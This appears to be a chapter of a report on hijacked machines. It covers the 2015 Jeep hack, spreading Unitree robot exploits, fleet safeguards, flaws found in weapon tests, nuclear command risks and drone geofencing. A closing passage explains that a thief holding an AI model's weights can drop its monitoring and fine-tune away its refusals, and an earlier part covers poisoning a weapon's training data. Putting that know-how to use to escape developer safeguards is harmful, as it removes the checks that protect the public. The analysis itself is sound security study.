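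### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) showed that an attacker could take control of an ordinary 2014 Jeep without first getting close to it. Researchers had been sending their own commands over cars' internal networks since 2010, but critics had objected that an attacker would need to get close to the car first.

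The weakness was in Uconnect, the car's entertainment system, which accepted connections from the Sprint mobile network. The researchers could get from there to the systems that controlled the car. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), at low speeds they could stop the engine, brake suddenly or disable the brakes, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

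Fortune (2015) reported Miller and Valasek's estimate that as many as 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable to the attack. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, replied that the hack had taken rare expertise, a long time to program and "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle", according to The Washington Times (2015). But the researchers needed those things to develop the exploit, which is the fixed cost F of an attack. Once they had the exploit, they could use it on other vulnerable cars remotely.

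Two days after the story appeared, Fiat Chrysler had remote access blocked inside the mobile network, which protected cars without their owners having to do anything. It also recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install software that closed the connection, PBS reported. Owners could install it themselves with a USB stick or go to a dealer. In September the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles and said it knew of no injuries from such attacks (Fortune, 2015).

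The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered updates necessary but not enough. It advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications, so that someone who broke into the radio could not reach the brakes.

### Robots that could infect each other

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected two four-legged models and two humanoids. Owners send a new robot its Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. The robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone with the keys could pose as the owner. The robots also didn't check the settings they received, so an attacker could insert commands into them and gain full control.

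Bluetooth works only at short range, but a hijacked robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over too, so the attacker would need to get close to only one. As with a disease, the spread depends on how many new robots each hijacked robot takes over on average. If the average is one half, an outbreak that starts with one robot can be expected to reach two in all (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...). If the average is two, the tenth round alone adds 1,024, provided there are enough robots within range. The infection might spread easily among robots in a warehouse, while a robot in a private house would probably never come within range of another.

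The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted a robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, also describes an attack spreading from one robot to another as possible but not yet demonstrated.

Unitree responded less well than Fiat Chrysler had. The researchers first contacted the company in May, and it stopped answering them in July. Nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. A hijacker could stop a robot from installing new firmware, so a late fix might never reach robots that had already been hijacked.

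Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so the company may not be unusually careless. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the security design of Unitree's G1 humanoid the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, despite the shared keys. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), an audit of the four-legged Go2, found ten weaknesses, one of which let attackers register as the owners of unclaimed robots.

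In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU, a separate version of the humanoid. An attacker could exploit one from a nearby network and the other from Bluetooth range, and either gave full control of the computer that moves the robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth attack needed the target robot's key. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. Azdoufal had gained access to other people's vacuums through a similar failure to check ownership.

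Laflamme tested the attack's ability to spread with only two robots in one room, which gives little evidence of how far it would spread among robots in different buildings, with different settings and firmware. Unitree corrected the ownership check in July, before the disclosure, and Laflamme confirmed that this stopped the attack as demonstrated. But someone who had already obtained a robot's key could still use that key, and The Hacker News could not identify any firmware version that fixed the robots themselves.

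Remote access to robots appears to be common. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which attackers can exploit without physical contact. It also describes Shark vacuum cleaners that could command each other, but considers the practical risk to most British households small.

### How the cases compare

| Condition | Jeep, 2015 | Unitree robots, 2025 | Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 |
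|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Yes, by mobile network | Only from Bluetooth range | Only from Bluetooth range or a nearby network |
| Shared flaw | Yes, in up to 471,000 vehicles | Yes, in four models | Yes, in one confirmed model |
| Simultaneous action | Not shown | Possible, not shown | Tested on two robots |
| Physical force | Yes, but little control of steering | Enough to injure | Enough to injure |
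| No independent override | Only partly, since a driver was present | Not tested | Not tested |

No case met all five conditions. The Jeep case came closest, but the hackers attacked one car at a time and the driver could still steer.

A driverless taxi's software controls the steering and brakes, and there is no driver to take over. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. These faults were not attacks, but they show that one software problem can affect a whole fleet. They also show that a police officer's hand signal is not an independent override, because it works only if the car's software recognises it.

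### Estimating the deaths

We can roughly estimate the deaths from one attack by multiplying three numbers: the number of machines that share the flaw, the fraction of them moving under the attacker's control, and the average number of deaths each moving machine causes before someone stops it. If 100,000 cars share a flaw, 10 percent of them are moving under the attacker's control, and one person dies for every hundred of those moving cars, the attack kills 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 100 people.

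The number of deaths per moving car is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what the attacker can make the cars do. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people by driving a lorry through a crowd. If each of the 10,000 moving cars killed one person, 10,000 people would die. But few cars are near a crowd at any moment, and people would leave the streets once they understood what was happening. The Foresight scenario also requires control of steering at high speed, which Miller and Valasek did not have in 2015.

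Driverless fleets are still small. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Robotaxis spend more of the day on the road than private cars do. If half of them are moving during an attack and the death rate per moving car is the same, an attack on the 4,488 recalled cars would kill about 22 people. An attack on 20,000 would kill 100, as many as an attack on 100,000 private cars.

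The millions of cars in the Foresight scenario would therefore mostly have to be ordinary cars with an internet connection. More than 40 million of these were on American roads by 2019, according to *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019). Nearly all had a driver, who might be able to stop the car or steer it away from people.

### Safeguards for fleets

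Three safeguards each reduce a different number in the estimate. A carmaker or regulator can use *varied software* so that fewer cars share any one flaw. *Staged updates* go to a small part of the fleet first, so the maker may notice a malicious update before most cars have installed it. A *separate braking controller*, a simple computer with its own sensors, can stop the car whatever the main computer does, which reduces the deaths per moving car.

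The figures below are illustrations based on three assumptions: cars are split equally among four software systems, the maker stops a malicious update after it has reached 1 percent of the fleet, and brakes prevent nine in ten deaths.

| Safeguard | Cars sharing the flaw | Share moving under the attacker's control | Deaths per moving car | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
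| Varied software | 25,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 25 |
| Staged updates | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Separate braking controller | 100,000 | 10% | 0.001 | 10 |
| All three | 25,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.025 |

Varied software makes each attack less deadly but may not reduce the average number of deaths. Suppose each software system has a 1 percent chance of being successfully attacked each year. If all the machines run one system and an attack on it kills 100 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 100 = 1 a year. If the machines are split evenly among four systems, so that each attack kills 25, the expected number is 4 × 0.01 × 25, which is also 1. But if the systems fail independently, the chance of 100 deaths in one year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million.

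Variety among car models may not limit how many cars one attack can take over, because different models often contain the same parts. The 2015 recall covered thirteen models from four brands, from a sports car to a heavy pickup truck, because they used the same entertainment system. Maintaining four separate systems also costs more than maintaining one, and each may get less attention from people looking for flaws.

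Staged updates look the most effective in the table, but they help only if the attack comes through an update. They would not have stopped the Jeep attack, which used a flaw that the cars already had. An attacker could also write an update that does nothing unusual until every car has installed it. The maker would then have to find the malicious code by inspecting the update during the waiting period. An attacker who controls the update servers could skip the stages, so the cars themselves would have to enforce the delay, for example by each waiting a random number of hours before installing anything. The delay would also slow urgent repairs.

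A separate braking controller works against any kind of hijacking, as long as the main computer cannot reprogram it or switch it off. This follows CERT's advice to isolate the systems that matter most for safety. The controller also has to work without a remote command, or with a very well protected one, because if a company can stop all its cars with one message, so can an intruder who learns to send it.

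### Cities full of stopped cars

Stopped cars can also do harm. Vivek and colleagues modelled what would happen if hackers disabled many connected cars at once. Their results cover blocked roads and delayed ambulances, but not cars driven at people.

In simulations of a three-lane road, traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of cases. Disabled cars block a road when they are too close together for another car to pass between them. On a two-lane road, this happens when two disabled cars in different lanes have centres less than 14 metres apart. If the cars are scattered at random over a road L metres long, the probability that a given pair, with one car in each lane, blocks it is (14/L)(2 − 14/L). For one kilometre this is about 2.8 percent. Six disabled cars in each lane make 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 1 − (1 − 0.028)<sup>36</sup>, or a little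 over 60 percent. Six cars per kilometre in each lane is less than 5 percent of the number in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the general formula to the street map of Manhattan. The street network broke into disconnected pieces at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, or about 10 percent of the cars that would fit on the roads, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. The four largest carmakers each accounted for around a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. According to the model, disabling all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40 percent chance of breaking up the network, and disabling two makers' cars would almost certainly do so.

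Driverless taxis alone could not have this effect yet. In the Manhattan model, the road network as a whole stayed well connected with up to 2,500 cars disabled, although in one run that number blocked over 70 percent of the roads in one neighbourhood. Waymo's largest city fleet, in San Francisco, had just over 1,200 cars in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

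An attacker who could choose where the cars stopped would need fewer of them. Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, found that almost 80 percent of the fastest rush-hour routes in Boston passed through 5 percent of the junctions. In Vivek's model, if hackers blocked some of those junctions, jams would fill half the city's road space in two to four hours. The model probably overstates the damage, because its jams can only grow and it doesn't include towing cars away or persuading drivers to stay at home. Even in this model the city has some time to react, and Vivek proposes using traffic speeds, accident reports and social media to detect an attack early.

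Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate communication networks. A break-in at any one would affect only 5 percent of the cars and have less than a 10 percent chance of breaking up the street network. This works best if the communication networks also use different software, because an attacker could use the same exploit on all 20 if they shared a flaw.

### What the absence of attacks shows

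Nobody is known to have committed a mass killing with hijacked machines. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler knew of no malicious hack of its cars, and Vivek and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they could not check their predictions against a real large-scale attack. This is a fair reason for scepticism, because tens of millions of connected cars have been on the road for years and researchers have repeatedly published ways to break into some of them.

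The people most able to carry out such an attack may have little reason to. Criminals usually want money, and a terrorist can rent a lorry without spending months on an exploit. Both explanations depend on hacking being difficult, and it could become easier. If they are right, the danger probably comes less from lone attackers than from governments, which can pay for the work and may want to harm an enemy's cities without sending soldiers.

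Eleven years without an attack is also a short record for judging a rare event. If the chance of an attack were 10 percent every year, there would still be a 31 percent chance (0.9<sup>11</sup>) of seeing none in that time. And the yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant, because the machines are changing. The record comes almost entirely from cars with drivers, who provided an override that robotaxis do not have. If Waymo reaches its target, nearly four-fifths of its cars at the end of 2027 will not have been in service in November 2026.

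The lack of attacks so far is good evidence that hijacking ordinary cars is not currently an easy or attractive way to kill many people. It is much weaker evidence about a future fleet of 100,000 driverless cars running the same software. Waiting for a first attack before adding safeguards would also be expensive. A company can fairly quickly change how it sends out updates, but a separate braking controller is hardware, and if the original design lacks one, someone has to fit it to each car by hand.

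## Taking over military weapons

Most of the public evidence about hacking weapons concerns American ones, and it shows that many of them had the same ordinary security flaws as civilian machines. They had these flaws even though armies buy weapons knowing that an enemy will try to defeat them, while people who buy cars and household robots rarely ask about security. The evidence is less clear on whether an enemy could fire a weapon by hacking it.

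An attacker can try to *disable* a weapon so that it stops working, *misdirect* it, or *command* it. Misdirecting means giving the weapon or its crew false information, so that it works as designed but attacks the wrong target or flies to the wrong place. Commanding means sending orders that the weapon accepts, which is hijacking in the full sense.

### What testers found from 2012 to 2017

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of tests in which Defense Department teams tried to hack weapons under development. Nearly all the major weapons tested this way between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions.

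A team of two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers could look up on the internet. One team made a message appear telling operators to insert two quarters to continue, and another took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens live.

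The operators often did not notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Another system's intrusion alarm worked, but its operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. An earlier assessment of one weapon had already found 20 vulnerabilities, and the programme had fixed only one.

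The testers worked under restrictions that an enemy would not face. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. One weapon depended on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks. The tests mostly imitated attackers of basic to moderate skill, and none that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

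Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were secure, citing the security measures they had installed. Some of these weapons had never been tested. Other officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers received design information and access that an enemy would lack. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries have more time and money than testers do, and that the extra information and access let testers imitate them. This is a good answer if the enemy is a rival state, which can spend years stealing design documents, but a weaker one if the enemy is a small group.

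These results do not show that an enemy could have launched anything. GAO did not name the weapons or explain what "full control" included, to protect secrets. It also counts radios and satellites as weapon systems. The makers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some weapons did better than others, and one kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could physically reach it, such as a visitor touring a ship.

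### The latest reviews

The Pentagon's weapons test office, DOT&E, judges whether new systems can survive attack. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives results for 12 systems. Six passed, two passed in part and four failed, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) had passed. The improvement could easily be luck, since at least six of 12 systems would pass about one year in eight even if each still had a 30 percent chance. The office also still reports that its tests are limited because testers may not attack some networks.

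Early cybersecurity testing appears to have become less common. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer major programmes completed key assessments on time than in the year before. Of 19 programmes on a faster track meant to take five years, only four had done these assessments on time or planned to. Most programmes also lack a strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside its own network. Some said they did not need one because their weapon has no network connection.

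Two of the programmes that test late are upgrading the B-52 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons. One is replacing the engines and cockpit displays, and the other is replacing the radar. Each plans to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production starts, when there is less time and money to fix any problems.

The test office has shrunk since May 2025, when the defense secretary ordered it to cut civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. The cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If the office reports fewer vulnerabilities in future, this may be because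 the weapons are more secure or because fewer people are looking for flaws.

### Weapons without a crew

In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Vignard separates the weaknesses that autonomous weapons share with ordinary ones from those that are particular to autonomous weapons or especially serious in them. The shared weaknesses include coding errors, jammed communications and back doors hidden in commercial parts.

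The software in autonomous weapons learns to recognise targets from labelled examples, so someone who tampers with the examples can change what the weapons attack. If enough pictures of ambulances were labelled "military truck", a weapon might learn to fire on ambulances. An enemy can also deceive the sensors of a correctly trained weapon. Vignard gives the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that a person still recognises it, but a self-driving car's software reads it as a speed limit sign.

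Strict permissions inside the weapon would not prevent either attack. An attacker can deceive the sensors without breaking into the software, and may have corrupted the training examples at a supplier years earlier. The weapon can therefore attack the wrong people while its authorised owner is still in control.

The lack of a crew also makes it harder to notice that something is wrong. An autonomous weapon may patrol for a long time without radio contact, when its owner cannot check on it. Suppose an enemy has a 1 percent chance each day of finding and using a flaw in a deployed weapon. The risk is 1 percent for a one-day mission but about 60 percent (1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup>) for a 90-day patrol. Even when operators are watching, they may not recognise an attack. Vignard points out that learning systems sometimes make surprising but good decisions, as the Go program AlphaGo did in 2016. Operators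 who are used to such surprises can no longer treat surprising behaviour as a sign that an intruder has interfered.

An owner could keep a radio channel open to repair, recall or shut down the weapon, but an enemy could attack that channel too. Some people instead want more autonomy, because a drone that needs no pilot keeps working when an enemy jams its radio. Autonomy protects against jamming, the easiest way to disable a drone, but it makes other attacks harder to notice.

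### When every copy fails at once

Class breaks affect weapons as well as locks and cars. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that if one autonomous weapon starts attacking the wrong targets, others of the same type may do so simultaneously. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them seldom make the same one at once.

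Suppose a faulty drone attacks one wrong target every ten minutes, and its owner needs an hour to stop it. That drone makes six wrongful attacks. If 500 drones share the fault and meet the conditions that trigger it, they make 3,000 in the same hour. This could happen by accident, or an enemy could cause it at a time of its choosing.

An enemy might also benefit from misdirecting just one weapon, because this could put hundreds of others out of service. Vignard expects that after a single friendly-fire incident, an army might ground every weapon of that type while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

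Armies could reduce this risk by buying weapons that run different software. But weapons from different suppliers have to work together in battle, and Vignard warns that they may react to each other in ways nobody predicted. Testing every combination is slow and expensive, so armies have a strong reason to standardise.

### What attackers have actually done

| Aim | What the attacker needs | Evidence from tests | Evidence from conflicts |
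|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | A way to block the weapon's signals or crash an essential part | Strong | Strong, mostly from jamming |
| Misdirecting | A way to deceive its sensors, its data or its crew | Strong for civilian machines | Strong for false navigation signals, disputed for the capture of a large drone |
| Commanding | Access, knowledge of its commands, and a way past its safeguards | Some, with few details | No confirmed case of an enemy firing one |

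Disabling a weapon is the easiest kind of attack. In some tests that GAO reviewed, merely scanning a system for weaknesses made parts of it shut down. In Ukraine, both sides routinely jam drones, which requires a strong radio signal but no software flaw. Hackers can also cut communications. On the day Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used.

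Attackers often misdirect drones by faking satellite navigation signals, because civilian receivers cannot check who sent a signal. In 2012 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin sent a small helicopter drone false signals indicating that it was rising, so it began to descend. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone, and an Iranian engineer said his colleagues had tricked it into landing in the wrong place. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence has settled the matter.

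The evidence that attackers can take control of military weapons comes mainly from tests, including one in which two people took full control of a weapon system in a day. In 2015 a German magazine reported that hackers had made a German Patriot missile battery in Turkey carry out unexplained commands, but the German government said it had no evidence of this. Cheap commercial drones are easier to take over, and security companies sell equipment that takes control of some models by radio and makes them land. Other well-known intrusions gave the attackers no control. For example, insurgents in Iraq used $26 software to record the unencrypted video that American Predator drones were sending.

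Armies have several defences that make commanding a weapon harder than disabling it. *Isolation* keeps a weapon off public networks. *Redundancy* provides a second sensor or computer that can reveal a false reading. *Secrecy* stops attackers from buying a copy to practise on, as researchers could with the Jeep and the Unitree robots. *Human checks* require a person to arm the weapon or approve the shot.

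Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past each of these four defences, and that the chances are independent. The chance of getting past all four and commanding the weapon is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent. If the weapon is autonomous and nobody checks its attacks, that chance rises fivefold, to 0.8 percent. An attacker who only wants to crash the weapon might need to defeat just the isolation, and would then succeed 20 percent of the time.

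These defences are weaker than they sound. The Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. A weapon used by the million is hard to keep secret, because the enemy will pick up some that failed to explode. One insider might also defeat several defences together, so the chances of breaching each one are not independent. Engineers can build stronger protection, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA did with a hack-resistant helicopter, but few weapons have it.

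The absence of confirmed takeovers is still good evidence that enemies cannot easily fire each other's major weapons. It is weaker evidence about what they could do in a large war, because a state that had found a way to take over an enemy's weapons would want to save it for such a war.

### Nuclear command

*Nuclear command and control* is the network of sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. An intruder who wanted to launch a nuclear missile would have to get past crews, codes and locks on the weapons. But an intruder could help start a nuclear war without launching a missile.

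A hacker might create a false warning of an attack. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise accidentally got into the American warning computers, and screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. An intruder could try to cause the same error deliberately and to falsify the satellite and radar data too.

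A false warning is more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders are far more likely to believe it. Suppose that a warning system detects every real attack and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. In calm times, when the chance of attack might be 1 in a million each day, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and an officer has good reason to doubt it. In a crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 100, about 91 percent of alarms would be real. A hacker who caused frequent false alarms in peacetime could also do harm by teaching officers to ignore alarms.

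Lost communication can be dangerous in a similar way. In October 2010, a hardware fault disrupted contact between an American air base in Wyoming and 50 of its nuclear missiles for most of an hour. This happened in peacetime, but during a war the same loss of contact could look like the start of an enemy strike.

Leaders might also fear that their own forces had been sabotaged by hackers. People have long worried that such leaders would launch early, while their weapons still worked. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargame study with 580 players. Teams played the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit against the rival's nuclear command, some that their own nuclear command had a vulnerability, some both, and some neither.

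Teams that had an exploit were more confident, and so more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of a vulnerability, which did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. Vulnerability did, however, encourage some teams to give commanders advance permission to launch, or to automate part of the process, so that a cyberattack could not block the order. Both measures weaken the kind of human check that Petrov and Arkhipov provided.

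A game cannot reproduce the fear or responsibility of a real decision, so the low rate of early nuclear use is only mildly reassuring. The finding about confidence is more useful because it identifies a danger that better security could reduce. If a government doubts that its exploit will work, it has less reason to risk using it.

Uncrewed nuclear weapons would depend more on software. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that uncrewed nuclear vehicles could be lost to accidents or hacking, with no crew on board to step in. Ballistic missiles also have no crew and can't be recalled after launch, but they stay under guard until someone fires them, and their flight takes about half an hour. An armed drone or torpedo on a long patrol could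 be out of reach for days, so its owner would have to decide in advance what it should do if contact failed. A weapon programmed to continue might reach a city if it had been deceived, but an enemy could stop one programmed to turn back by jamming its radio.

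## Software limits that must bind the owner or user

A weapon that no enemy could jam, deceive or hijack would still attack whatever its owner told it to attack. Security against hijacking can even make misuse by authorised users worse, because it makes it harder for anyone else to interfere.

Suppose intruders have a 2 percent chance each year of turning an armed fleet on civilians, and the fleet's owner has a 1 percent chance of ordering the same thing. Perfect security cuts the total risk from about 3 percent to 1 percent. Now suppose a more brutal owner has a 10 percent chance of giving the order, and foreign hackers would stop half of those attacks if the fleet were insecure. Perfect security then raises the total risk from about 7 percent to 10 percent.

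*Use control* is the engineering term for technical limits on who can operate a weapon or system and under what conditions. To restrain a brutal owner, these limits must withstand tampering by someone who physically possesses the machine, can take as long as necessary, and normally has the right to replace its software.

### Nuclear weapon locks

Around 1960 the United States kept many of its nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. American inspectors found German and Turkish aircraft ready to take off with nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield how he would stop an unauthorized takeoff, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

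A *permissive action link* is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. It separates possession from use, since a base can store the bomb while a distant headquarters keeps the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that this would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

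1. Stop one deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting on their own. He did not think they could keep a captured weapon unusable, because a captor with enough time might get around the lock. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

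In later designs, engineers buried the lock deep inside the weapon, where it interrupts the arming circuits. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it. The lock therefore only has to resist a captor long enough to detect the attempt and disable the weapon.

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise, but anything that makes an unauthorised launch harder can also block an authorised one. The American military resisted the locks for years. Wiesner thought the equipment was simple enough that installing it in a hurry would not make the weapons less reliable. But he acknowledged that a weapon would be useless if its code never arrived. He answered that commanders could keep the code at any level, and could even give it to the American officer who guarded the weapon. Giving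 that officer the code would make the weapon as ready to use as it was before the locks, but with as little control over its use.

Some commanders put readiness first. The code at American missile silos was reportedly eight zeros for years. The navy long went without code locks at sea because messages to submarines are unreliable, and instead required most of the crew to take part in a launch. When two NATO members fought in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks. The military eventually accepted locks partly because they let it scatter weapons in a crisis to protect them from attack without losing control of them.

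Permissive action links bind the people who hold a weapon, but not the government that holds the code. A president could start a nuclear war with or without them. To restrain the president, somebody else would have to hold part of the code.

The design would also be difficult to apply to small drones. Very few people can rebuild a nuclear bomb after ruining it while trying to break its lock, but someone who ruins a drone's computer can replace it.

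### No-fly limits in consumer drones

DJI, the company whose robot vacuums Sammy Azdoufal accidentally accessed, is also the world's largest drone maker. In 2013 it introduced *geofencing*, a built-in limit on where a drone may fly. Fortune (2015) described a later version in which the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot when it was near one and would not enter it. Pilots with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves, but they had to apply to DJI to unlock the strictest ones, such as those around some airports.

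Some drone owners paid to remove DJI's flight limits. According to Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*, a Russian business called Coptersafe sold circuits and software that did this for hundreds of dollars. Its spokesperson said he got the idea when DJI's limits hindered his own aerial video company, even where local officials had authorised its flights. Many customers thought owners should decide where to fly their drones. Kevin Finisterre, who later helped to disclose the flaw in Unitree's robots, told Vice that Coptersafe's products worked and that simpler methods existed.

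DJI responded with an update meant to block such changes, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017). But the company had already told Vice that its safety systems were "advisory" and designed for "the average responsible person".

As with other exploits, once one skilled person found a way around the drone's software limits, unskilled customers could buy it. A failed attempt cost an owner at most the price of a replacement drone.

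The value of such a limit depends on whom it needs to stop. Suppose that each year 10,000 drone users would stray near an airport by mistake and ten want to cause a crash. A limit that stops 99 percent of the mistakes but none of the attackers reduces dangerous flights from 10,010 to 110. That greatly improves air safety, but a weapons limit is meant to stop people like the ten attackers.

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but leaves the decision to them (DJI, 2025). It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. In a follow-up, DJI denied that the change was political and called the old system "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". It pointed out that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had chosen other measures, such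 as Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate.

DJI's best argument was about delays. A pilot could get instant permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, and still have to wait for DJI's staff to review an application to unlock the drone. Rescue services had the same problem. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a Colorado government page, gave them a model letter to send to the company on letterhead. A private company in China was in effect deciding when American firefighters could fly their drones, even after their own government had given permission.

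DJI's other assurances are weaker. The company said there was no evidence of greater risk after the European change, but that change was only a year old. It also said Remote ID makes enforcement much easier, but Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* disagrees, because the technology has limits and many owners of older drones probably don't comply. A person planning an attack also has a reason to switch off the drone's Remote ID broadcast.

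The old system also had gaps. On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, a DJI drone flying illegally over the Los Angeles fires collided with a firefighting aircraft and badly damaged its wing. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cites the collision as a warning about drones without geofencing, but DJI was still enforcing its zones at the time. A drone can apply a temporary restriction only after downloading it, so one that hasn't connected recently may not have the zone on its map.

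American regulators still prefer to make pilots responsible for staying out of restricted airspace. In 2026 the FAA proposed letting critical facilities obtain flight restrictions over their own property, generally up to 400 feet. Such a restriction, which sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) compares to a "virtual no trespassing sign", works only if pilots obey it.

### Safeguards that a thief can strip out of an AI model

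The safeguards on an AI model have a similar weakness. A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine what it can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a weapon, and run separate programs that watch for misuse. These safeguards hold as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers only send requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the monitoring programs, and can train it further until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing than building the model did. The developer can't repair or recall the stolen copy.

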